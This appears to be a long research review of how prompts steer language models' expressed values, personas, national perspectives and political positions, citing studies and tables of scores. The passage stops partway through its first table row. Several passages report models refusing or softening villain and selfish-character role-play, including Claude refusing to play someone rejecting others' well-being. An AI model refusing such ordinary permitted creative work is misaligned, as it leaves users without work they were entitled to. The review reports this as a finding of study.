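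In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used fictional characters to test the link with safety training. They told models that they were expert actors, gave them one of 800 characters and had LLM judges deduct points for lapses from the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71), so models had difficulty with selfish characters as well as villains.

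Yi and colleagues blame safety training and point out that the Claude models, which are known for it, ranked only 10th to 16th of 18 as villains. The rest of the ranking fits this explanation less well. Grok-4 came 13th with 2.54, level with the Claude models, although in VALUEFLOW it was among the models least likely to refuse and most willing to drop benevolence. Qwen3-Max came last. Models often replaced scheming with open aggression, as when Claude Opus 4.1 turned a duel of wits between two manipulators into a string of insults and threats. This fault is neither a refusal nor a softening of the characters, which suggests that playing a convincing villain takes skill as well as willingness.

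### Predicting survey answers

Kim and colleagues also tested whether value profiles help a model answer as a real group would. They used 5% of the data in OpinionQA, a dataset built from American opinion polls, to estimate the values of 22 demographic groups. They then put each group's profile in the prompt and asked the model to predict the group's most common answer to other questions. The comparison prompt named only the group.

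| Model | Group name only | Profile of duties | Profile of Schwartz values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.5% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| Phi-4 | 53.2% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 57.5% | 59.4% | 58.2% |

The profiles raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The largest single gain was for Phi-4 on religious groups, from 44.5% to 58.9%. The project page reports an improvement on every demographic attribute, but in the paper's results for GLM-4, naming the group alone did better than either profile on region, education and ideology.

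The gains also don't follow the order of controllability. Phi-4 barely moved in the main experiment but gained the most here, and GLM-4, from the most controllable group, gained the least. Phi-4 had the lowest starting accuracy, so extra information could help it most. It may also find it easier to predict what a group would say than to speak as someone who rejects kindness. Simulating survey respondents and writing in character may therefore require different skills, and a ranking on one task could mislead someone choosing a model for the other.

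The profiles have a somewhat unfair advantage over the group name because they contain information from the group's own answers. A stronger test would be to put a few of those answers in the prompt. If that worked as well as the profiles, the values would add nothing beyond the data they came from.

### Gemma-3 as judge and subject

The judge in the main experiment, Gemma-3-27B, is also one of the ten tested models and belongs to the most controllable group. Kim and colleagues chose it because, of the judges they compared, it was the least swayed by the order of the texts. That is a good reason, but the model could still favour its own writing.

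If Gemma-3 added a constant bonus to the scores of its own answers, the bonus would cancel out, because each shift is a steered score minus a default score. A bigger worry is that Gemma-3 may detect selfishness or kindness more easily in its own style of writing. It would then score its own steered answers further from the middle than equally strong answers from other models. This bias could inflate Gemma-3's result, and perhaps that of Gemini, which comes from the same company, but it would hardly explain the results of Grok-4 and GLM-4.

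Gemma-3 was also one of the five models used to build the scale, along with Phi-4, Qwen3, Mistral and gpt-oss. Being one of the five brought no obvious advantage, since Phi-4 moved least.

The researchers tried other judges and found that scores varied less between judges than direct ratings had. They report this check only for default answers, but the concern is about steered ones.

Twenty-five people also provided 2,000 ratings and 1,500 comparisons or rankings. VALUEFLOW's scores differed from the human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.5 for direct ratings by Gemma-3 and 4.2 for those by Phi-4 and Mistral. People and VALUEFLOW agreed 85.3% of the time about which of two texts better expressed a value. The two texts were 2.8 points apart on average when they disagreed and 6.4 when they agreed, so most of the errors involved texts of similar strength.

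This is good evidence that the scale matches human judgement, at least for short texts like those in the database. But the study describes the material only as "sampled texts", and its one example is a sentence about a crush on a co-worker, not a steered answer from a model. The human checks therefore don't show whether people would find as much movement in Gemma-3's answers as its own scores indicate. People, or a judge from outside the ten models, could test Gemma-3's place in the ranking directly by scoring a few hundred steered answers from each group.

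## Ten models asked to choose between conflicting values

A manager can be ruthless without despising kindness if they think winning matters more. Kim and colleagues asked models to value or reject particular things, whether or not those things conflicted in a given situation. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, instead described situations in which two values conflict and had ten models speak for each side. The models include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

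### From 12 conflicts to 1,440 questions

The researchers paired conflicting values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Power and achievement each conflict with universalism and benevolence, which gives four pairs. Pairing the three openness values with the three conservation values gives nine more, but the researchers dropped hedonism against security because hedonism conflicts mainly with conformity and tradition. For each of the 12 pairs, they wrote three scenarios, one each from public, professional and personal life, for 36 in total.

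Each scenario has eight prompts. One is neutral, two assign roles on opposite sides of the conflict, and one demands a choice in an emergency. The other four invite praise or criticism of each of the two values. Each prompt has five versions, which makes 1,440 questions across all scenarios. GPT-4o wrote the scenario texts by filling in details such as the place or the kind of harm.

In one scenario, a country plans a huge upstream project, such as a hydroelectric dam that causes severe droughts, which will secure its dominance over the region and devastate the ecosystem downstream. The neutral prompt asks what the people involved should do and why. A second prompt tells the model to answer as a national strategist intent on maximising state power, and a third as an environmentalist who campaigns for ecological justice. The strategist is the supporting role and the environmentalist the opposing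 one when the researchers measure power, and the roles are reversed when they measure universalism.

GPT-4o also judged the answers, rating from 1 to 6 how much the writer resembled someone who holds the value as a core principle. The researchers then subtracted the tested model's average rating over all its answers, so a positive score means the value is more prominent than usual for that model. The table gives two models' average scores for each value over all the scenarios that involve it.

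| Model and value | Opposing role | Neutral | Supporting role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, power | −1.94 | −1.77 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, universalism | 0.30 | 1.73 | 2.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, power | −1.91 | −1.41 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, universalism | −2.01 | 1.92 | 2.12 |

### Right order, small steps

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the supporting role scored higher than the neutral prompt, and the neutral prompt higher than the opposing role. This order held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Of the other seven, four were ties and three were reversals of at most 0.17 points. The supporting and opposing roles differed by 2.46 points on average, ranging from 1.58 for security to 3.20 for power.

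A model that ignored its role and scored at random would get about one order in six right, so chance can't explain 93 correct orders. But the test doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on power with −1.95 for the neutral prompt and −1.98 for the opposing role. Each figure averages 30 answers, so a single answer rated one point lower would explain the difference. The test counts this pass the same as Gemini's on universalism, where the opposing role lowered the score by 3.93.

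Averaging each model's published gaps over the ten values gives a different picture from counting correct orders.

| Model | Values in the expected order | Average gap between roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 3.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 3.49 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10 | 3.15 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 2.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 2.62 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 10 | 2.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 1.99 |
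| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 1.31 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 7 | 1.24 |

GPT-5.6 Sol got every order right but had the second-smallest gap, while Qwen3-Max got two orders wrong and had a gap more than twice as large. Anyone choosing a model for its controllability would learn more from the gaps than from the orders, though a bigger gap isn't always better. Neither measure can detect a model overshooting into caricature, because the roles set no target strength. They also miss the kind of side effects that Chang and colleagues found, because the judge rated only the two values in conflict and not the other eight.

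For some values, half of the expected order is also close to automatic. Averaged over the ten models, the supporting role raised power by 3.03 points, while the opposing role lowered it by only 0.17. For universalism, the supporting role added only 0.08 points and the opposing role took away 2.72. The neutral answers already strongly favored universalism, so an environmentalist role had little room to raise it further. This is why universalism accounts for four of the seven failures to show the expected order. Reporting the shift in each direction separately, as Blandfort and colleagues do, would make such cases visible.

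The scenarios probably contribute to the lopsided defaults. In another, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse, in one version from a heart attack, and must choose between helping and finishing. Hardly any adviser would recommend finishing. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a stricter way to build such dilemmas, in which several models check that both sides are about equally defensible and that the wording favours neither. Neutral answers to such dilemmas would be more likely to fall in the middle, and both halves of the order would then test whether a model can be steered.

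In another experiment, the researchers replaced the roles with a direct order. They told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as somebody "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", followed by the name and definition of a value. In all 20 trials, ten per model, the chosen value ranked first among the ten. Two of these values had already ranked first before the order, but hedonism rose from last place in GPT-5.2 and power from last place in Qwen3-Max. This is strong evidence that the models follow a blunt instruction, but weaker evidence of fine control, because ranks don't show how far apart the values are and few users want an adviser with only one principle. The judge's prompt also contained the value's definition, so a model could earn a high rating largely by repeating its instructions.

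### Claude in the two studies

Kim and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4 in their least controllable group, while Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a perfect score for order. Because the versions differ, both results could be correct even if the studies measured the same thing.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies disappears when the models are compared by how far their scores moved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks seventh of ten by average gap. In the opposing role, its universalism score fell by 1.43 points, less than in any other model except GPT-5.6 Sol. So Claude moved less than most other models in both studies, although the order test didn't show this in the second.

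That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's benevolence score fell from 2.16 with the neutral prompt to −0.24 in the opposing role, a drop of 2.40 on a scale that spans five points. Claude Sonnet 4 had barely moved on the same value when told to reject it strongly. Both studies scored free writing, so the answer format doesn't explain the difference.

The wording of the request may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues told the model that it rejected the well-being of people close to it, and Claude sometimes refused to play such a person. In the scenario with the collapsing rival, the role opposed to benevolence is an athlete who cares about records and a legacy. A model playing the athlete has to put something ahead of kindness but doesn't have to be hostile to anyone, so it has much less reason to refuse.

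The study of fictional characters by Yi and colleagues fits this account. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same version as in the value conflicts. The model scored 2.89 for selfish characters, better than the average for all the models. It scored 3.37 for flawed but good characters, so selfishness did lower its score. Giving both versions of Claude both kinds of request would show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the wording.

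### Values that held up under criticism

Zhang and colleagues also looked for limits to steering. In one set of prompts, they told the model that critics think a value can hinder progress or cause harm, and asked it to assess the criticism and discuss the value's downsides. In a matching set, they told it that supporters think the value is essential, and asked about its benefits. They used GPT-4o to rate each answer's attitude to the value from −2 (strong rejection) to +2 (strong defence).

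When the prompt invited criticism, universalism still averaged +0.79 and self-direction +0.57, and neither was negative in any model. Benevolence averaged +0.24 and security +0.03, though each was negative in half the models. The other six values were negative in all ten models. When the prompt invited praise, most values scored above zero, but power averaged −0.06 and conformity −0.11.

The researchers call the first four values "comparatively protected" and suggest that there may be some values that models won't abandon. The prompt doesn't test this very hard. It asks whether the criticism is valid, so a model can follow the prompt and still find the case against universalism weak. The scoring rules also give +1 to an answer that admits some risks but affirms the value overall, as a balanced essay on a popular value normally would. A tougher test would be to tell the model to make the strongest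 case against the value and see whether its answer still defended it.

The roles come closer to such a test, and universalism's score fell further than any other value's between the neutral prompt and the opposing role. Models seem to defend universalism when asked to evaluate it, but readily argue for something else when given a character with other priorities. Security is a better candidate for a value that resists steering. It kept the highest average score of any value in the opposing role, although it barely stayed above zero when the prompt invited criticism.

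Emergency prompts changed the models' priorities in a different way. These prompts said that any delay would mean total failure, banned compromise and demanded an immediate choice between the two values. All ten models gave security more priority and hedonism less, and nine gave achievement more. Preferring safety to pleasure may just be a sensible response to a crisis. The researchers also tried a milder version on Qwen3-Max that mentioned limited time but no catastrophe, and the resulting shifts correlated at 0.74 with those from the standard version. The alarming language is therefore not the only cause, though both versions conveyed urgency.

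### Acting on a value and endorsing it

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a prompt can make a model act on a value it doesn't endorse. Power is the clearest example. An instruction can put it first among the ten values, yet the models assessed power slightly negatively even when the prompt invited praise.

The distinction matters in practice because someone who wants a model to argue one side of a debate needs only compliance, whereas someone who relies on an agent to be careful needs that value to persist when no prompt mentions it. But comparing the two scores doesn't establish which values a model endorses. One score comes from answers given in a role or under an instruction, and the other from essays written with neither. GPT-4o also rated the role answers for their attitude to the value, but the researchers' comparison uses only the essays' attitude ratings. A strategist's speech in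 favour of power would presumably count as a strong defence of it. Treating the essay as the model's real opinion assumes that a prompt without a role reveals it. Kovač and colleagues reject that assumption because they think every prompt brings out some perspective. The essay prompt could bring out that of an even-handed analyst.

Better judging wouldn't solve this problem. Three students rated 150 answers from six of the ten models. GPT-4o's ratings of how far a writer held a value correlated with theirs at 0.75, and the students' ratings correlated with one another at 0.76. For attitude to the value, the figures were 0.74 and 0.76. GPT-4o evidently rates these texts much as people do, although the sample left out four of the newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But the students saw only the same text, so they could judge whether it defended power but not whether the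 model would favour power elsewhere. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the related objection that if human ratings don't measure the intended thing, a judge that agrees with them doesn't measure it either.

A score can also be wrong because the judge fails to recognise the value it is rating. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether a model can recognise a value in ordinary language before asking whether it endorses that value. A model used as a judge needs the same check. Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk by giving GPT-4o a definition and having it rate only the two opposed values in each scenario, which are harder to mix up than neighbours on the circle.

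A model that endorses a value should express it consistently across different kinds of question, but models' consistency is limited. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared ten models' answers on the PVQ with their choices in 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. The two profiles had an average correlation of only 0.32. The correlation was 0.41 for 47 people who took a shorter version, so a weak link between stated values and choices is not unique to models. This weak link doesn't prove that either group's stated values were insincere, because advice about a particular job or marriage depends on much besides general priorities.

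Huang and colleagues also gave four models two versions of the same task. The models were right 88.7% of the time on average when told to pick the option that best fitted a named value, and slightly less often when told to answer as someone who holds that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. The researchers interpret the lower scores as resistance to role-play, but the models may instead have played the role realistically, since a person who values achievement will sometimes put a friend first.

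Zhang and colleagues also found that tradition and benevolence had higher priority in the conflicts than in the PVQ profiles for all ten models, while conformity had lower priority for nine. However, in their version of the PVQ, they told each model to compare the person described with the guidelines it had been trained to follow, while in the neutral scenarios they asked what other people should do. A model could answer both consistently and still produce two different profiles.

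Measuring a model's internal activity removes the need for a judge, but the measurement still has to be interpreted. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity which of Schwartz's values a conversation expresses. They applied it to three open models in conversations about two of the same oppositions, universalism against power and self-direction against security. When the assistant's instructions and a simulated user favoured opposing values, the side that matched the model's default usually prevailed. This pattern looks more like a standing preference than any single answer does. But the probe learned from texts that people had labelled with values, so it too detects whether a value is expressed, not whether the model endorses it.

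The two studies also found different defaults. All three of Liscio and colleagues' models favoured self-direction over security, while nine of Zhang and colleagues' ten scored higher on security than on self-direction with the neutral prompt. The studies used different models, scenarios and measures, so either ranking could be accurate for its own test but a poor guide to what the same model would put first elsewhere.

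## Answering as people of a given country

When a prompt tells a model to answer as an Egyptian, researchers can compare its answers with those of real Egyptians. The aim is to match those answers, so a larger shift is better only until the model reaches them. With a prompt to put power first, researchers can check only whether the model gives power more weight.

Most of these comparisons use the World Values Survey (WVS), which has questioned people around the world in waves since 1981. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), its latest completed wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. To produce the national perspective, researchers either name a country or nationality in the prompt or ask the question in the country's main language without naming the country.

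*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, put ten World Values Survey questions, in English, to five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought the GPT-4 models' answers closer to those of its people in 71% to 81% of cases.

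### Measuring the distance from a country

Researchers first have to reduce a country to numbers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* takes the simple course: *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) defines a country's profile as the share of its people who take the affirmative side on each topic. Other researchers use the average answer. Liu and colleagues compare the whole spread of answers, which they obtain from a model by having it state a percentage for each option. Their score for one question is

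alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the measure of work that the IBM benchmark also uses. Suppose a country and a model answer a question about the importance of politics as follows (the figures are invented).

| Answer | Country | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very important | 40% | 10% |
| 2, rather important | 30% | 80% |
| 3, not very important | 20% | 10% |
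| 4, not at all important | 10% | 0% |

Both average 2.0, so comparing averages shows no distance, even though the country's answers vary more than the model's. W is the sum of the gaps between their running totals, counted from the top answer. The country's running totals are 40%, 70% and 90%, and the model's are 10%, 90% and 100%. The gaps are 30, 20 and 10 points, so W is 0.6 and the alignment is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80.

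Alignment scores also tend to look high. A model that gave every option 25%, using no information about this country, would score 0.83, higher than the model with the right average. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 had the highest average score across countries, at 0.86. The score for giving every option 25% varies with how people in each country answer, but a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 can matter on this scale.

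### Ten models and eleven countries

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared the two ways of inducing a national perspective. They put 63 questions, 24 from the VSM and 39 from the WVS, to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all ten. They paired each of 11 countries with one language, and fluent speakers checked the translations. They repeated every prompt 12 times, varying the randomness settings and the system message, which produced 332,640 answers.

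One version of the prompt gave no perspective, and the researchers dropped it from most of their analysis because the models kept switching between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure "not at all important" on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. The other versions asked for the perspective of "a human" in the local language, or of a person of the given nationality in either the local language or English.

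The table gives average correlations between the models' answers and people's, from the 2025 preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values*. "Order of countries" measures whether the models' answers on a given question or dimension rise and fall from country to country as people's do. "Profile of the country" measures how closely the models' pattern of answers for a given country matches that of its people, over the 23 WVS questions that varied enough to be useful.

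| Prompt | VSM, order of countries | WVS, order of countries | WVS, profile of the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language and nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English and nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Language alone was the weakest method on every measure, although the models did respond to it. On the WVS, changing the language made answers vary between countries almost as much as naming the nationality in English did, and on the VSM it made them vary more. But most of this variation bore little relation to how people in those countries differ, so measuring only how much answers varied would have made language look effective.

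Adding the local language to a named nationality made the order of countries worse and the profiles very slightly better. With only 11 countries, a correlation must be about 0.6 or higher for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the result for any one model on any one question is unreliable. How the three prompts rank on the order of countries is more reliable, because that ranking was similar across models and on both questionnaires.

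The VSM results also suit the questionnaire better than the 2023 results do, because its owner intends it for comparing societies. English prompts that named a nationality put the countries in roughly the right order on individualism (correlation 0.78) and power distance (0.62). Changing only the prompt's language did not reproduce the order on power distance (−0.04).

### Religion in six countries

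The importance of religion was among the questions on which models did best. Its scale runs from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important").

| Country | People | Models, local language only | Models, English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1.03 | 1.89 | 1.08 |
| Turkey | 1.52 | 2.72 | 1.69 |
| India | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.27 |
| United States | 2.30 | 2.79 | 2.28 |
| Germany | 2.73 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
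| Netherlands | 3.17 | 2.89 | 3.50 |

For Egypt, the distance between the models and the people fell from 0.86 when the prompt only used Arabic to 0.05 when it stated the nationality in English. The average across all 11 countries fell from 0.59 to 0.21.

Germany showed the opposite pattern. Answers to prompts in German came within 0.02 of the German average, but models told in English to answer as Germans rated religion much less important than Germans do. When told to answer as Indians, they rated it more important than Indians do. In these cases the prompt moved the models in a sensible direction but too far. A correlation wouldn't reveal this, because exaggerating the differences between countries leaves their order intact.

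On some moral questions, the models instead understated the differences between countries. People's views on whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable differ greatly from country to country, but the models' answers varied less than half as much, even when the prompt named the nationality.

### The pull toward four countries

The next table compares the models' profiles with those of the people they were prompted to answer as, and with those of Americans. All the prompts were in English and named a nationality.

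| Perspective | Correlation with that country | Correlation with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| United States | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Germany | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Egypt | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Russia | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Iran | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Brazil | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Turkey | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| India | 0.20 | 0.72 |

When models answered as Indians, their answers were far closer to those of Americans than to those of Indians. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of Turkey, Brazil, Iran, China and Russia. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers were on average much closer to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan than to those of people anywhere else in the study.

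The Egyptian perspective was the least affected by this pull. The prompts asked for an Arab perspective, but the answers correlated less with those of Egyptians (0.48) than with those of Indians (0.57), Turks (0.62) and Iranians (0.67). The models may have drawn on a general picture of a religious and conservative society instead of what they knew about Egypt.

People in Japan answer these questions much like people in the other three favoured countries, although Japan may seem the odd one out. The models' answers therefore seem to tend towards a single profile that the four countries share. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté describe this profile as fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. Some of its preferences persist even when the models answer for a country whose people don't share them. For example, 84% of Chinese respondents included good manners among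 the qualities to teach children, but only 26% of the models' answers on behalf of China did.

English-heavy training data is a likely cause, but it can't be the only one. Meta tuned its Llama model for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet the model matched the Netherlands and Japan much better than India and Brazil. The Chinese models showed the same pull as the American ones. Post-training that rewards balanced and tolerant answers could produce such a profile in any country, though this study couldn't test that.

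### Evidence in favour of the local language

Liu and colleagues found more benefit from using the local language. They gave eight models 144 WVS questions, using three kinds of prompt in both English and the local language: one with no steering, one that named the country, and one that also included five examples of how its people had really answered. Using the local language improved alignment in more than 82% of 240 combinations of prompt, model and country. When the prompt named China, the average alignment score across the models was 0.836 in English and 0.859 in Chinese.

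The two studies measured different things. If a local-language prompt moved every country's answers closer to those of its people, it could raise Liu and colleagues' score without improving the order of countries. The local-language questionnaire also contains the wording that people answered. The WVS translated "having casual sex" as something closer to sex with frequently changing partners in German and sex outside marriage in Arabic, so the English question differs slightly from the one those respondents answered.

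GPT-5, the newest model in the test, gained almost nothing from the prompt's language once the prompt named the country. Its score rose from 0.895 to 0.898 for China and stayed at 0.913 for Germany. Perhaps weaker models need both cues while a stronger one needs only the country's name, but two countries are too few to establish this.

### What models know and what they express

Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". Asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. They measure it as

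gap = accuracy in English with the country named − accuracy in the local language with no country named

They tested seven models on questions with one local and one American answer, such as whether George or Sergey is the more common name "here". They asked the questions with and without a sentence naming the country, such as "I live in Turkey". In the 2025 version of the study, naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. This gap was smaller for the larger model in each family, falling from 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 22 for the 27-billion one, and from 37 points for the small Llama 3.1 to 20 for the 70-billion one. Adding one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap. The models had the local knowledge but needed a stronger cue than the question's language to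 use it.

These are questions of fact, however. Russians can agree that Sergey is a common name in Russia while disagreeing about obedience. The nearest equivalent for values is *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, which tested four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions derived from the WVS. Three of the four matched real populations best when asked to predict, in the third person, how people in a country would answer. Telling the model to be such a person, or that its user was one, worked less well or less reliably. So even when a prompt names the country, asking a model to play a person from there can elicit less of its knowledge than asking it to describe the people. The gains were mostly on questions about religiosity, gender roles and attitudes to work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult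 under every wording.

### Stereotypes and lost variety

Naming a country can also make a model's writing less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without naming the country, and measured how similar the stories were. Naming the country raised average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For GPT-4o, the rise from 0.317 to 0.324 was within the margin of error. An LLM judge found the stories written with the country named more stereotypical. Inducing the culture through the model's internal activity instead avoided much of both effects.

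Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors from five countries and told it to avoid clichés. For death in India, 17 of 20 answers used the same image, a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it into the sky. The image comes from a real school of Indian philosophy, so each answer is defensible, and the problem is visible only in the repetition. For success in India, the metaphors included stepwells, hand-woven cloth and musical training, and they varied almost as much as when no country was named. The answers seem to narrow where a culture has one famous image for the subject. The study tested only this model, and only in English.

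Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found cruder examples. Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama began several of its Russian answers with "Comrade".

A model that stereotypes a country's people can still score well on a survey. Nearly all Egyptians in the WVS call religion very important, so a model that portrays every Egyptian as devout gets the average almost exactly right. But Germans are divided on religion, and a model that portrays them all as indifferent misrepresents them. Matching a country's average answer is therefore weak evidence that a model could simulate a varied group of people from that country.

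### The objection that the format decides the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the results of such surveys reflect the questionnaire's design as much as the model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

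They found the same instability in a less direct test. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated their preference between the versions. Preferences shifted when the models had to give reasons first, when the rating scale had more points, and when the model played a careers adviser instead of a hiring manager. Asking for reasons had a very large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation but almost none on power distance. Some of these prompt changes alter more than layout, though, since a person who has to justify a choice may reasonably choose differently.

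Khan and colleagues revisited a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. They also got a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference. But when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The ranking alone is therefore poor evidence of a strong preference, though the neutral answers could hide a weak one.

Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people of each country, then compared the models' distance from people with the distance between people in different countries. The models' distance was 6.14 times as large with an instruction taken from earlier research, and 1.94 times as large with an automatically optimised prompt that included examples of real answers. They conclude that people from any other country are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model told to represent it.

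Each country is probably represented by its average answer. If so, the comparison is a stricter test of the models than it appears, because a model that picks one option will usually differ from the average, as a real citizen would. In the invented country above, with the four answers placed on a scale from 0 to 1, a randomly chosen citizen is typically 0.33 from the national average. If country averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries are typically about 0.16 apart. A real citizen would therefore score a ratio of about 2, much like the optimised prompt.

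This can't explain the ratio of 6.14, which on the same assumptions would put the models almost the full length of the scale away from people on a typical question, worse than guessing. A misread answer scale seems a more likely cause than a mistaken idea of national opinion, and examples of real answers would help to correct it. Either way, the result is stronger evidence for the general warning about format than for the claim that models can't be steered.

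Liu and colleagues come closest to a reply to Khan and colleagues, although they weren't responding to them. They shuffled the answer options, cut the number of examples in the prompt and changed the percentages in those examples. The models' alignment scores for each country correlated at 0.966 or more with the original scores, so which countries a model resembles most is fairly stable. This doesn't show that the answers themselves stayed the same, because the correlation would stay high even if a new format raised or lowered the scores for all countries together.

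For the same reason, the objection applies more to some of Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's results than to others. A layout that pushes every answer towards the top of the scale changes the distance between a model's answers and Egypt's, but it doesn't necessarily change the order of the countries. The English prompts used the same layout for every nationality, so layout alone can't easily explain why naming the nationality improved that order. The local-language prompts differed in wording and script as well as implied culture, so the translations may have caused some of the variation that matched no real difference between countries.

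## Political roles in small and large models

The layout of a questionnaire can change a model's answers as much as the perspective in the prompt, so a fair comparison of small and large models has to average over many layouts. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, did this with a political questionnaire, which they gave to four sizes each of two open model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Models in the same family share much of their training, so differences between them are more likely to come from size, though a developer may still train its small models differently. Newer models have overtaken both families, but most developers of leading commercial models don't disclose the models' sizes.

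### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001, consists of 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores each respondent from −10 to +10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The scoring formula is secret, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and worked out the weights from the scores it returned. Their formula reproduces the official scores to within about 0.003 points.

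Eighteen statements count towards the economic score, 43 count towards the social score, and one counts towards neither. Each economic statement has more weight, so chance affects that axis more. Random answers would typically give a score about 2.0 points from the centre on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A fixed answering habit can distort the scores more than random answers do. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, so it would look authoritarian even if it had processed none of the statements.

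### Three hundred versions of one test

The researchers varied the language of the test, its introduction, the wording and position of the instructions, and the answer labels and their order. When they assigned a role, they also varied its length and wording. These choices allow 134,400 combinations, from which they drew 300 for each model and role. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly, so each of the 14 languages came up about 21 times. Each version had 62 statements, so each model gave 18,600 answers per role. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each answer label instead of having it write an answer.

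The versions also covered all four combinations of answer order and label order, so a model that always picks the first option, or always picks A, ends up at the centre of the compass on average.

The five roles were libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left, authoritarian right and centrist. Some prompts gave only a short political label, and others described the role's principles in several sentences. The models also took the test with no role.

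### Agreement with the role

Directional agreement is the share of statements on an axis for which the model's most probable answer is on the side the role calls for. Each statement has four possible answers, two on each side, so a model that ignores the statements scores 0.50.

The social axis needs a correction to keep the chance score at 0.50. Agreeing moves the score one way on 31 of its statements and the other way on 12, so a model that agreed with everything could score 31/43, or 0.72. Debevc and colleagues calculate the share separately for the two groups of statements and average the results. The model that always agrees then gets 1 on one group and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.50.

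The table shows agreement on the social axis, except in the last column. The first column of scores gives the share of libertarian answers, because a model with no role has no target.

| Model | No role | Libertarian left | Authoritarian right | Authoritarian left | Authoritarian left, economic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
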